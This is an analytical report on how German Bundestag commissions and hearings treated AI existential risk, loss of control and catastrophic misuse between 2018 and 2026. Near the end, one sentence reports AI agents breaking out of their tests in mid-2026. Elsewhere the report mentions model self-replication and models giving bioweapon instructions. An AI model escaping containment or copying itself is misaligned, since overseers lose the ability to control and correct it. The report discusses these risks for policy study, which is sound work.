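# AI existential risk in the German Bundestag: commissions, hearings and debates, 2018 to 2026

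## How the Bundestag takes expert advice, and what its first AI commission said

The Bundestag is the elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament. Its members work in parliamentary groups (Fraktionen), normally one per party, though the Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian allies, the CSU, form a single group.

The Bundestag takes advice from outside experts in several ways. In a study commission (Enquete-Kommission), members of parliament and experts work together for a limited time and write a report with recommendations. In a public hearing (öffentliche Anhörung), experts invited by a committee make statements and answer questions. An expert discussion (Fachgespräch) is a less formal version of the hearing. The parliamentary groups mostly decide which experts come. For example, footnotes in the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* for a 2023 hearing on generative AI show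 whether a group or the committee's chair proposed each expert. Members can also raise issues in writing. In a motion (Antrag), a group asks the Bundestag to state a position or to call on the government to act. A minor interpellation (Kleine Anfrage) is a set of written questions that the government must answer in writing. Interpellations do not need a majority, but motions do, so opposition motions usually fail.

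The 19th Bundestag (2017 to 2021) had six parliamentary groups: the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), who governed together, the right-wing populist AfD, the liberal FDP, the Left and the Greens. The same parties entered the 20th Bundestag (2021 to 2025), where the SPD, Greens and FDP governed together until late 2024. The Left lost its status as a full group after a split in 2023. The 21st Bundestag, in office since 2025, has no FDP members, and the CDU/CSU and SPD govern together again.

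It makes sense to look for three kinds of danger separately in every report, hearing and motion. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The distinction matters because a politician can worry about AI-designed pathogens without believing that any AI system will ever escape its operators, and because a loss of control might not kill anyone.

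### Nineteen politicians and nineteen experts

The Bundestag's first AI commission began as an economic project. In a May 2018 resolution, CDU/CSU and SPD said AI would become a decisive factor in competition between companies and wanted Germany to take the lead in innovation (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). They announced a motion for a study commission on AI's opportunities and challenges. The FDP and the Left joined in (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, 2018), and the Bundestag set up the commission that June. Its full title was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential".

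In an English summary of the final report, the Bundestag (2020) describes the commission's task as examining existing and future impacts of AI on different areas of society and drawing up recommendations for lawmakers. "Future impacts" could easily have covered long-term risk.

Half of the commission's 38 members were experts. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists all 19 experts under the parliamentary groups, and the groups treated them as their own. For example, the SPD group presented its choices to the press in *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018), about two weeks before the first meeting.

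| Group | Experts, with their field or post |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Susanne Dehmel (Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association); Wolfgang Ecker (chip design); Alexander Filipović (media ethics); Tina Klüwer (language technology); Antonio Krüger (German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, DFKI); Jörg Müller-Lietzkow (media economics); Sebastian Wieczorek (machine learning at SAP) |
| SPD | Sami Haddadin (robotics); Jan Kuhlen (law); Lena-Sophie Müller (Initiative D21, a network on digital society); Lothar Schröder (the trade union ver.di) |
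| AfD | Boris Hollas (computer science); Knut Löschke (IT entrepreneur) |
| FDP | Aljoscha Burchardt (language technology, DFKI); Andrea Martin (IBM) |
| The Left | Florian Butollo (sociology of work); Katharina Zweig (accountability of algorithms) |
| Greens | Hannah Bast (algorithms and search); Stefan Heumann (technology policy) |

Judging by these job titles, no group used a seat for a specialist in AI safety or long-term risk. Zweig perhaps came closest. Her Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern critically examined how people and institutions handle algorithms, according to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018), but she studied decision systems already in use. Job titles are weak evidence of what people think or have written, and any of the 19 could have raised these subjects.

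The experts also took political sides. Six of the CDU/CSU's seven experts joined its members of parliament in signing the group's dissent from the commission's chapter on data. Butollo signed the Left's dissent on business and work. But Filipović and Müller-Lietzkow, the two media scholars on the CDU/CSU side, did not sign the group's dissent on media markets.

The commission did most of its work in six project groups, each chaired by a different parliamentary group: business (CDU/CSU), government (the Left), health (the Greens), mobility (FDP), media (AfD), and work, education and research (SPD). Because the project groups were divided by field, a danger specific to one field, such as a biased system in a job centre, clearly fell to one of them. Dangers from very capable AI in general could only come up in the overarching part of the report, which dealt with definitions, law, ethics and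 other shared topics.

### Page 50

The commission delivered its report on 28 October 2020, as printed paper 19/23700. It runs to about 800 pages and includes 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. Schröder, the trade unionist from the table, and Röspel, the SPD's lead member on the commission, compiled a collection of verbatim passages with page numbers (Schröder and Röspel 2020). The decisive passage for existential risk is on page 50.

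The commission deliberately described AI systems instead of defining AI. It called them intelligent systems of hardware or software that humans design to solve complex problems in the digital or physical world. It was mainly interested in learning systems, for which humans set only a starting configuration. Such a system trains on data to learn how to fulfil a task, and it keeps adjusting how it works. The commission conceded on page 49 that people often find the behaviour of these systems hard to follow.

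The commission wrote that no existing AI system came anywhere near human abilities, and that scientists disagreed about how near AI could come at all. It considered such a development very unlikely in the short or medium term, so it decided to concentrate on "weak" AI systems, meaning those already in use or whose use seemed realistic within the next few years.

Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, traces the distinction between weak and strong AI to the 1980s. It describes weak AI as carrying out specific tasks, while strong AI would reproduce or simulate human intelligence in full, including consciousness and intentions. By limiting itself to weak AI, the commission excluded superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, which is the usual starting point of arguments about extinction. It also left little room for systems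 in between, which could be good at a great many tasks without being conscious or humanlike. The chatbots on which committees took evidence from 2023 fit neither category well.

This is a defensible way to keep a two-year project manageable, but it is incomplete as an argument for ignoring existential risk. The premises concern how likely something is and how soon it might come. Whether a parliament should think about it also depends on how bad it would be, which the passage on page 50 does not address.

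Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) had made this point in German five years earlier. Their discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (a foundation devoted to doing as much good as possible), covers risks from everyday AI, automation and unemployment, general intelligence and superintelligence. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of its six authors. They held that risks on such a scale deserve very serious attention even if their probability is low. That conclusion is compatible with everything on page 50. To reject it, the commission would have needed a further claim, for instance that the probability is negligible or that nothing useful can be done so early. The second claim is a respectable position, but the commission would have had to argue for it.

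The commission was not alone in its view, since many German researchers at the time regarded warnings about superintelligence as hype or speculation. Its forecast nevertheless looks worse in hindsight. In July 2026, Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) described the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with very strong abilities across the board) between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, as plausible, and judged Germany insufficiently prepared for it. Bitkom is a trade association with its own reasons for wanting politicians to treat AI as urgent, so its estimate is not neutral. But a member of its management sat on the commission, and ten to twenty years after 2020 is arguably what most people mean by the medium term.

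### How the commission dealt with fear

The commission treated public fear of AI mostly as a problem of understanding. Its members repeatedly criticised the term "AI" as emotionally charged and likely to trigger exaggerated hopes and fears. They recommended education and information campaigns to give people a more realistic picture. On page 80 they noted that AI systems have a reputation for being almighty and unfathomable, and suggested that this might be due to a lack of transparency, poor intelligibility, and too little information about the norms that govern the systems. The project group on business described the 2030 it hoped for, in which the population has "demystified" AI and regards it as intelligent software that takes work off people's hands.

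The same project group wanted effective prevention of undesirable developments as well as information, so this was more than public relations. But better explanations of present software, such as a label on a chatbot, can only calm fears about that software. They don't address worries about what AI might become in twenty years.

In its English summary, the commission also rejected halting the changes that AI will bring to work and private life: "It is neither possible nor would it make sense to halt this change." The summary itself gives no argument for this claim. The commission wanted to shape the change and, if need be, limit the risks.

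### Control, weapons and misuse

Control of AI was a theme of the commission's work, though not in the sense of a system that nobody can stop. Schröder graded the report against 21 trade union demands on a traffic-light scale. He gave green to the demand that AI be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times, and to a binding check for dangers before a system is used. He gave red to protection for whistleblowers. Schröder was judging his own commission, and he was looking for points he could use in later negotiations.

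The passages behind such grades concern individual decisions and the people involved in them. The project group on government asked whether officials ever contradict an AI recommendation in their daily work, considered it an open question, and called for research into the psychological and sociological effects. The overarching part of the report ruled out black-box systems for administrative decisions that involve discretion, because a court must be able to review the reasons. The wording closest to loss of control in the English summary is a warning, in a recommendation on personnel data, about AI solutions "no longer under the deliberate control of the people concerned".

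All of this is relevant to loss of control in the stronger sense. If officials stop overruling a machine that is usually right, they give up some control even though no system has resisted them. The commission saw that possibility clearly, but in these passages it did not connect it to systems that pursue goals of their own.

On page 64 of its report, the commission recommended avoiding a blanket suspicion of AI and limiting requirements to high-risk applications, with transparency demands that depend on how critical each system is. It wanted the existing authorities for each sector to do most of the supervision. Members could not agree on sorting AI systems into risk classes in advance, as the government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed. Rules like those the commission recommended work well when the danger comes from how a system is used, as with a faulty diagnosis or an unfair rejection,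 but less well for a general system whose capabilities make it dangerous whoever uses it and in whatever sector.

The commission discussed machines that kill only in connection with autonomous weapons. The project group on government agreed that the world should outlaw lethal autonomous weapon systems, but disagreed on whether negotiations should aim at a ban. It added that the lack of a generally accepted definition had made the subject harder to deal with. The recommendation sounds firmer in the English summary, where the federal government must work towards "a worldwide ban" in a way that lets as many states as possible take part. The difference probably comes from translation, because the German word *Ächtung* can mean a moral and political outlawing that stops short of a treaty ban, and English has no good equivalent. Schröder's green mark for the demand to ban such weapons therefore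 looks a little generous.

Autonomous weapons count only partly as catastrophic misuse. People would use them deliberately and they could kill on a large scale, but the commission's reader shows a dispute about diplomacy and definitions, with no scenario of mass casualties. The other forms of misuse the commission took up were political manipulation, deep fakes (fabricated but realistic images or recordings), social bots and the targeting of voters with personal data, all of which are harms to democracy. The commission finished its work during the Covid-19 pandemic and added a chapter on it to the report, but that chapter deals with how AI could help contain an outbreak.

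The sixteen-page English summary does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or biological weapons. That is decent evidence about the commission's priorities, but the words may still occur somewhere in the 800 pages and 71 dissents.

### Reception

The governing parties were pleased. René Röspel, speaking for the SPD in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), acknowledged that AI frightens many people and said the commission had therefore also tried to make the debate more factual. AI was, in the words of the report, ultimately just the next stage of digitisation. He listed successes related to work: research on the labour market and on how people and machines interact in companies, a debate on the future of social insurance, and stronger co-determination, the right of German employees to a say in company decisions.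 Andreas Steier of the CDU, another member of the commission, stressed that AI must serve people and not the other way round. Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a mammoth work that would remain useful for a long time.

At a public presentation a month earlier, all six groups had given closing remarks, with Peter Felser speaking for the AfD and Mario Brandenburg for the FDP. The programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), includes a panel on AI as saviour and bogeyman, which dealt with the economy and jobs.

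The opposition mostly questioned whether the government would act. In March 2020 the Greens tabled a minor interpellation (Bundestag, 2020) because they wanted the government to adopt recommendations before the final report and feared it would otherwise settle matters in ways at odds with the common good. A Bundestag paper from years later, which cites the report as 19/23700, records the Left's objection that more than 200 AI applications were running in the federal government's area of responsibility while the commission's recommendations for the public sector, including those on risk classes, were not being applied.

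Outside parliament, a commentary on the report in a business informatics journal, *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie*, raised the question of whether AI is a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom. No party or outside critic is known to have objected to the decision on page 50, although one of the 71 dissents may well contain an objection. The three dissents mentioned in the English summary are about data, media markets, and business and work.

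## What experts and members said in the hearings on ChatGPT and generative AI, 2023 to 2024

The study commission set strong AI aside in 2020 because it seemed far off. In November 2022 the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write letters, essays and computer code. Within months, two Bundestag committees invited experts to discuss it.

By then the larger dangers of AI were in the news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. On 30 May many leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit,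 calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The digital committee held its public hearing on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) between these two events, on 24 May 2023. According to the transcript, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), nobody mentioned the letter or human extinction during the two-hour hearing. Experts and members mentioned loss of control and catastrophic misuse a few times, usually in a sentence or two.

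### Ten experts, eighteen questions

The table follows the Bundestag's list of experts and adds what each of them mainly talked about.

| Proposed by | Expert | Main concern at the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha | Vague rules that tie up small European firms |
| CDU/CSU | Doris Weßels, business informatics, Kiel | Slow and fragmented government, too little funding |
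| SPD | Christian Kellermann, HTW Berlin and DFKI | Poor evidence on what AI will do to jobs |
| SPD | Sandra Wachter, technology and regulation, Oxford | Liability for everyone from developer to user |
| Greens | Natali Helberger, law and digital technology, Amsterdam | Continuous monitoring of risks, the power of large providers |
| FDP | Rasmus Rothe, chair of the German AI Association (KI-Bundesverband) and co-founder of the company Merantix | Rigid rules that drive founders and investors away |
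| The Left | Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI | Legal guardrails, even if products have to wait |
| Committee chair | Philipp Hacker, law and ethics of the digital society, Frankfurt (Oder) | Rules that fit the use of a system |
| Whole committee | Ulrich Kelber, federal data protection commissioner | Fundamental rights and personal data |
| Whole committee | Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of the BSI, the federal office for IT security | Explainable systems, faster work on testing standards |

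The AfD is not listed as nominating any of the experts, although its member Barbara Lenk questioned them. As with the study commission, none of the listed experts held a post devoted to keeping very capable AI under human control.

The committee sent the experts 18 questions in advance, listed in the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2023). Many concern the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which was still being negotiated. Others deal with jobs, copyright, labels for AI-generated content, the protection of minors, Germany's dependence on American models, and unequal effects on different groups of people. None mentions extinction, loss of control or biological weapons.

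Two of the committee's questions could nevertheless have led the experts to discuss existential risk. In Question 10, the committee asked how far they shared the concerns in the Future of Life Institute's letter and whether they found its demands sensible. It described the signatories as including many recognised AI experts, but left the respondents to spell out what the concerns were. Question 16 covered the next stages of generative AI, including AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision), but the committee asked only where the greatest opportunities lay.

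### The letter, on paper only

In answer to question 10, Hacker (2023) wrote in *Stellungnahme* that regulation should concentrate on immediate risks such as data protection, discrimination and liability. Long-term risks deserved attention too, he wrote, but the proposed moratorium would not help with them. He considered a moratorium a good idea in principle if all relevant actors took part and it lasted long enough for lawmakers to produce sensible rules. He thought full participation was unrealistic, given the tensions with Russia and China and the competition among Western companies, and that lawmakers disagreed too much to produce such rules, certainly within six months. He added that even a long enough pause would raise hard questions about what states and companies outside it would do in the meantime.

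Hacker objected to the remedy but did not say whether the signatories were right about the danger. Elsewhere in his statement he is clearer about what he means by the long term, listing changes in the labour market, lost tax revenue and the use of AI by malicious actors. Only the last comes near the three kinds of danger, and his main examples of it are fake news and hate speech. A member who read that he took long-term risks seriously could easily have thought that he and the signatories meant the same thing.

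Weßels and Helberger answered other questions but skipped the one about the letter, and Kellermann wrote only about work. Andrulis, Muller, Kelber and Schabhüser also sent statements. ALLAI reports in *Catelijne Muller addresses the German Bundestag* that Muller answered the questionnaire in writing, so Hacker may not have been the only one to comment on the letter.

The letter did not come up in the hearing itself, partly because time was short. Each parliamentary group had five minutes in the first round and three in the second, for questions and answers together, so a subject came up only if a group was willing to use its time on it. By contrast, question 11, on the German AI Association's call for 300 million euros for computing infrastructure, did come up. Weßels mentioned the sum unprompted and called it a drop in the ocean, though an important one. Joana Cotar, who sat in the Bundestag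 without a group, then asked Rothe, the association's chair, whether it would be enough.

### What Weßels wrote about agents

The clearest written passage on human control is in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (Weßels, 2023), by an expert whom the CDU/CSU had proposed. Answering the question about opportunities, Weßels wrote that agents would make new kinds of automation possible but would also bring new challenges for human control and steering of generative AI. Her example was AutoGPT, which she thought looked like a new era. This experimental program uses GPT-4 to identify the parts of a complex task and then work through them largely on its own.

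This is an early form of the worry about loss of control, and in hindsight she chose it well. But she did not say what might go wrong or what parliament should do about it, and she quickly moved on to robots. No member asked her about agents. Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) asked her about competing ministries, and Lenk asked about the task force she wanted to set up.

Weßels also discussed "alignment", the term researchers use for making AI systems act as people intend, and treated it as a problem of whose values count. OpenAI had stated that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content, and she objected that no worldwide standard exists for what should be disallowed. Her objection is sound, but it assumes that developers can make a system follow whichever values they choose, which people who worry about loss of control doubt. The committee had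 invited her focus on values by asking about regulating AI according to certain values without turning it into "artificial ideology".

### Two lists of risks

Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the committee, opened the hearing by naming risks that lawmakers had to get under control. She mentioned the protection of fundamental rights, rule-of-law procedures, trustworthy products, consumer protection, data protection and security. Hacker then said the most important risks concerned data protection and data quality, transparency, non-discrimination, sustainability and content moderation, by which he meant fake news and hate speech.

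Neither list contains any of the three kinds of danger by name. The table shows which items come closest.

| Kind of danger | Closest item for Rößner | Closest item for Hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Fundamental rights, if one thinks of the right to life | None |
| Loss of control | Trustworthy products, security | Transparency |
| Catastrophic misuse | Security | Content moderation |

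Most of these matches are weak. The German word *Sicherheit*, which Rößner used, covers both safety from accidents and security from attackers, so it could include a system that escapes its operators or one that helps a terrorist. But she put it at the end of a list about consumers and products, where most listeners would probably have thought of data leaks. Transparency would help people notice a system behaving in unintended ways, but Hacker said developers should disclose things like the origin of training data, performance figures and harmful content.

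Rößner listed things worth protecting, and almost any disaster would damage some of them. Hacker listed areas in which lawmakers already had rules or drafts, such as data protection law and the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. A danger not covered by any law was unlikely to appear on his list. Both speakers offered their items as examples, so the lists suggest what came to mind first but don't show that either speaker would have denied other dangers.

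### Self-replication and a "biological bomb"

Catastrophic misuse came up in the hearing through the discussion of content moderation. In the second round, Rößner asked how German lawmakers could act against disinformation before the AI Act applied. Hacker proposed extending a mechanism from the Digital Services Act. Registered organisations, and perhaps a public authority, would test AI models with different prompts. If a model produced illegal hate speech or instructions for building a "biological bomb", they would tell the developers, who would have to fix the fault very quickly.

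This was the only reference to biological weapons that day, and nobody responded to it. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser (FDP), who spoke next, asked about coordination among the G7 countries.

Testing by outsiders is sensible and should cover dangerous biological knowledge. But a platform can limit the damage from a hateful post by deleting it after a complaint, whereas even one successful request for weapons instructions may be too many. The mechanism also relies on the developer being able to change the model. Weßels's statement noted that people were starting to run small models on their own computers, where nobody can regulate their use. She was thinking of manipulation and disinformation, but her point applies more strongly to Hacker's example.

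Muller came closest to discussing loss of control. In her opening statement, she listed the risks of large models, including manipulation, deepfakes, bias, invented facts and unexpected behaviour "such as self-replication", where a system copies itself. A system that did this without permission would be harder to switch off, but she did not explain this and no one asked her to.

Muller did make a general argument that would justify caution about such behaviour. She said she often heard that it was technically impossible for these systems to meet the requirements. She replied that if it were impossible to build a car with brakes, people would give up the car rather than the brakes. Most people had not known about these tools three months earlier, she said, and could wait until somebody had dealt with the risks. Her argument is similar to the open letter's, but she was speaking of putting products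 into use, while the signatories wanted to stop the training of new models.

Rothe acknowledged long-term risks twice. In his opening statement, he said they existed but that nobody yet knew what they would look like. He said even researchers close to the field could not tell what would be possible in 6, 12 or 18 months, let alone in five years. The study commission had been much surer of its forecast in 2020. Rothe concluded that fixed rules would soon be out of date and recommended private certification, with expert review for applications that need a high level of safety. The same uncertainty could also support the opposite conclusion, since a regulator who cannot foresee what a system will do has a reason to require tests before its release.

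Later, in reply to Funke-Kaiser, Rothe said he was as unsettled about the long-term consequences as companies like OpenAI surely were. He said this while arguing that heavy regulation protects such companies from smaller rivals. Funke-Kaiser then asked how much it would cost to comply with the AI Act.

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked Muller whether authorities should check high-risk systems and foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) before release, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had suggested to the US Senate. Muller said yes. The draft AI Act mostly let providers assess their own high-risk systems, and she wanted a third party to do it. Altman signed the statement on extinction six days after the hearing, but Domscheit-Berg raised his idea without mentioning the fears behind it and moved on to the German government's own AI systems.

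She then asked Schabhüser about insecure software written by AI, deception of users, the discovery of security holes and the creation of malicious code. He considered the potential threat fairly high but solvable, and doubted that the draft AI Act went into such depth. Neither mentioned power grids, hospitals or mass harm, so the exchange came close to the subject of catastrophic misuse but covered only cybercrime.

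### "AI is not an alien"

No one at the hearing called fears about the distant future a distraction from present harms, but Wachter and Helberger made a related argument about how people picture AI. Parsa Marvi (SPD) had asked how a society could negotiate its way to democratic generative AI, given that China wanted a socialist version and Elon Musk wanted one devoted to truth. Wachter answered that people make AI and express values in every design decision. She rejected the picture of AI as an alien that lands on our planet and has to be begged to adopt our values. Her example was face recognition software trained only on white faces, a mistake made in the laboratory long before anyone used the product.

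Rößner asked whether foundation models could gain power over public opinion. Helberger answered that the models' providers may have such power, but not the models themselves. She took up the image of the foreign agent, saying that large companies are behind this supposedly foreign agent and are joining forces with search engines.

This is a convincing account of responsibility. A company should not be able to blame its product for what it has built, and a parliament that imagines a mysterious new being may forget to regulate the firm. But Wachter went further and described AI as a system that mirrors our values with every design decision. That is true of a skewed set of training photographs, which someone chose. It is less clear for abilities that appear during training and that nobody chose, a problem Muller had named in her opening statement. The two experts contradicted each other on the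 point that matters most for loss of control, and nobody at the hearing compared their statements.

Helberger (2023), in *Antworten zu dem Fragenkatalog in Vorbereitung der öffentlichen Anhörung*, was more cautious about what developers can foresee. She wrote that many risks appear only once people use a model, so monitoring has to continue after release and include long-term effects on society. She added that independent experts need access, which several companies restricted in their terms of use. Her examples were disinformation and concentrated power, but such monitoring could also detect dangers that nobody had listed in advance. This makes it perhaps the most useful proposal of the day for all three kinds of danger.

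### Clay, screws and the AI Act

The experts' main legal dispute also bears on these dangers, although they argued about it in terms of costs and liability. Hacker, Andrulis and Schabhüser wanted to regulate mostly the uses of AI. Hacker compared foundation models to screws, which have to meet the strictest standards only when used in a spacecraft. He said duties for all such models would force developers to assess hypothetical risks that might never arise, which only the largest companies could afford. He told the committee that he had advised the European Parliament on the draft.

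Wachter said the technology itself was risky regardless of where people used it, and compared the models to clay, which can be poisonous whatever a potter makes from it. She was thinking of bias, data protection and misinformation, but the comparison fits catastrophic misuse even better, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone has chosen an application for it.

Hacker accepted that some risks were important enough for developers to deal with at the level of the model, and he included data quality, cybersecurity, sustainability and content moderation in this group. He could have added dangerous capabilities without changing the structure of his scheme.

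### The education and research committee

The committee for education, research and technology assessment held an expert discussion on ChatGPT on 26 April 2023, four weeks before the digital committee dealt with the subject. The discussion was based on a background report by TAB, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, which writes studies for the committees. Kai Gehring, the committee's Green chair, later called the report the first in the world by a parliamentary technology assessment body on AI systems that process language.

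Weßels also spoke at the April session. By her own account, she recommended a task force on AI education that would first train teachers and, through them, reach pupils and the wider public. She also wanted people to learn about the technology's limits. Lenk recalled the proposal in May. These accounts don't show whether anyone at the April session raised the larger dangers.

On 15 May 2024 the same committee held a public hearing on a CDU/CSU motion to strengthen AI as a key technology for Germany's future (printed paper 20/8414). The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024) lists seven experts: Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association, Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association, and the professors Boris Hollas, Kristian Kersting, Katharina Morik, Wolfgang Nagel and Ute Schmid. Hollas had sat for the AfD on the study commission.

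Gehring introduced the subject as one of using opportunities and containing risks. The first four experts then spoke almost entirely about money, computers and speed. Bienert complained that Germany had wasted four years while US companies extended their lead. Büttner-Thiel wanted Germany to compete to win in AI rather than only regulate it. Hollas, the most sceptical about the motion, warned that training very large models would block research supercomputers for weeks, and doubted that research institutes could provide the services companies needed.

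Kersting, who disclosed that he had invested in Aleph Alpha, compared the 700 graphics processors in a German research computer with the 10,000 at Meta. In passing, he cited the moratorium on large language models, which an open letter had called for a year earlier, and US limits on chip exports to China as examples of geopolitical pressure. He also argued that development was exponential, as people who want a pause do, and that ordinary grant procedures were therefore too slow.

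### How the groups used their time

The CDU/CSU treated AI as a question of competitiveness in both years. In 2023 Kemmer asked Andrulis which parts of the AI Act most needed changing and what bad rules would mean for Europe as a place to develop AI. Nadine Schön asked Hacker whether lawmakers should start again or pass the law more or less as it stood. The group's motion then set the subject of the 2024 hearing.

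The FDP went furthest in this direction. When Hacker suggested agreeing on some of the rules with other G7 countries first, the FDP's Funke-Kaiser asked whether this meant stepping on the brake. He meant slowing down the regulation, which was different from what Muller had meant by braking.

The questions from Lenk (AfD) overlapped with both. She asked whether the state should support German companies, as Britain was doing with a supercomputer costing about 900 million pounds, and how Europe could make more use of open-source models. The closest she came to raising a danger was mentioning the coming upheaval in the labour market.

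The SPD focused on people already affected by AI. Marvi asked about the origin of training data, labels, and workers' tendency to trust machines too much. He also asked about low-paid workers who have to sort traumatising material for AI companies. *Anwendungsmöglichkeiten von Foundation Models und Auswirkungen auf Arbeit und Beschäftigung* (Kellermann 2023) closely matched these interests. For the Greens, Rößner asked about large platforms, public opinion, copyright and carbon emissions. Her questions also prompted the remark about a biological bomb, which she had not asked about.

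The Left asked the most sceptical questions about the companies and the state. Domscheit-Berg asked about checks before release and about security, and Petra Sitte asked whether a company could avoid the AI Act by presenting a public chatbot as a research prototype. Muller answered that society should not serve as a free testing ground. She told the committee about a chatbot for children on Snapchat that had tried to persuade a Dutch child to meet it at Amsterdam's central station.

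## What the 2026 sessions on AI law, bioweapons and AI agents covered

The AI Act was still a draft when ten experts spoke to the digital committee in May 2023. It entered into force in August 2024, and on 23 March 2026 the committee heard from another ten experts about how Germany should implement it. The research committee then announced a session on AI and biological weapons for 8 July and one on the safety of AI agents for 9 October, topics more closely related to catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

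The available records are experts' written statements for the March hearing, a detailed programme for the July discussion, and little more than a title and a date for the October session. None of these includes the members' questions, so the only evidence of the parties' priorities is their choice of experts for March.

### What the AI Act demands of the most capable models

The March hearing dealt with a government bill (printed paper 21/4594), the only item on the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026). The Bundestag could decide which German authorities supervise companies and public bodies, how these authorities work together, and what help they offer small firms. It could not add to or soften the AI Act's main duties, because the Act applies directly in every EU member state.

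Most of that supervision concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Other rules apply to general-purpose models, broadly what the experts in 2023 had called foundation models. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

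The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties. They were already binding at the time of the hearing, but under the Act's original timetable the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026.

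The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its beginning, give examples of systemic risk. They include lower barriers to developing biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and problems of control when a model does not follow human intent. They do not include human extinction. European law thus mentions two risks that nobody took up in the 2023 hearing: Hacker's "biological bomb" and Muller's self-replication.

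### Ten experts on who should supervise whom

The table follows the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026).

| Proposed by | Experts |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Patrick Glauner (professor of AI, Deggendorf); Robert Kilian (German AI Association); Marvin Pawelczyk (Bitkom) |
| SPD | Miika Blinn (Federation of German Consumer Organisations); Lajla Fetic (appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit) |
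| Greens | Jonas Botta (German Research Institute for Public Administration) |
| The Left | Pia Sombetzki (AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions) |
| Whole committee | Klaus Müller (president of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways); Claudia Plattner (president of the BSI); Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider (federal data protection commissioner) |

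As in 2023, the list included no expert proposed by the AfD, although the party was now the largest opposition group. Two of the CDU/CSU's three choices represented business associations. None of the experts had a job dedicated to keeping very capable AI under human control, though the BSI's work on IT security is closely related.

Fetic (2026), one of the SPD's experts, mentioned systemic risk in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, but mainly criticised the number of supervisors. She expected at least a hundred German authorities to help supervise AI, whereas Spain and Poland had each named a single central authority. She feared that the German authorities would interpret the same rules differently, and wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to have more resources for coordinating them.

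As part of this argument, she mentioned systemic risks in three proposals. She wanted an official report on how the Act works in Germany to cover them, and the Bundesnetzagentur to search complaints from the public for patterns that might point to them. She also wanted the responsible Bundestag committee to hold regular hearings on the report, with extra hearings on request or after special events, particularly those involving systemic risks or serious harm to fundamental rights.

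The extra hearings would probably have helped most with loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Such a rule would have given members an obvious occasion to question the government after AI agents broke out of their tests in mid-2026. Complaints would help less with these risks. People can complain about an unfair refusal or an invented accusation, but hardly about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because that ability does no visible harm until someone uses it. Fetic took the Digital Services Act as her model here, but users of the large platforms it regulates can often see the harm themselves.

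Fetic also wanted more ambitious regulatory sandboxes than the government planned. In these sandboxes, companies try out new AI systems under supervision. She wanted them to offer legal advice and tests in simulated or realistic surroundings, partly so that the authorities would learn how the technology behaves. That experience would also help regulators judge dangerous systems, although Fetic was thinking of products that have some use for society but whose legal status is unclear.

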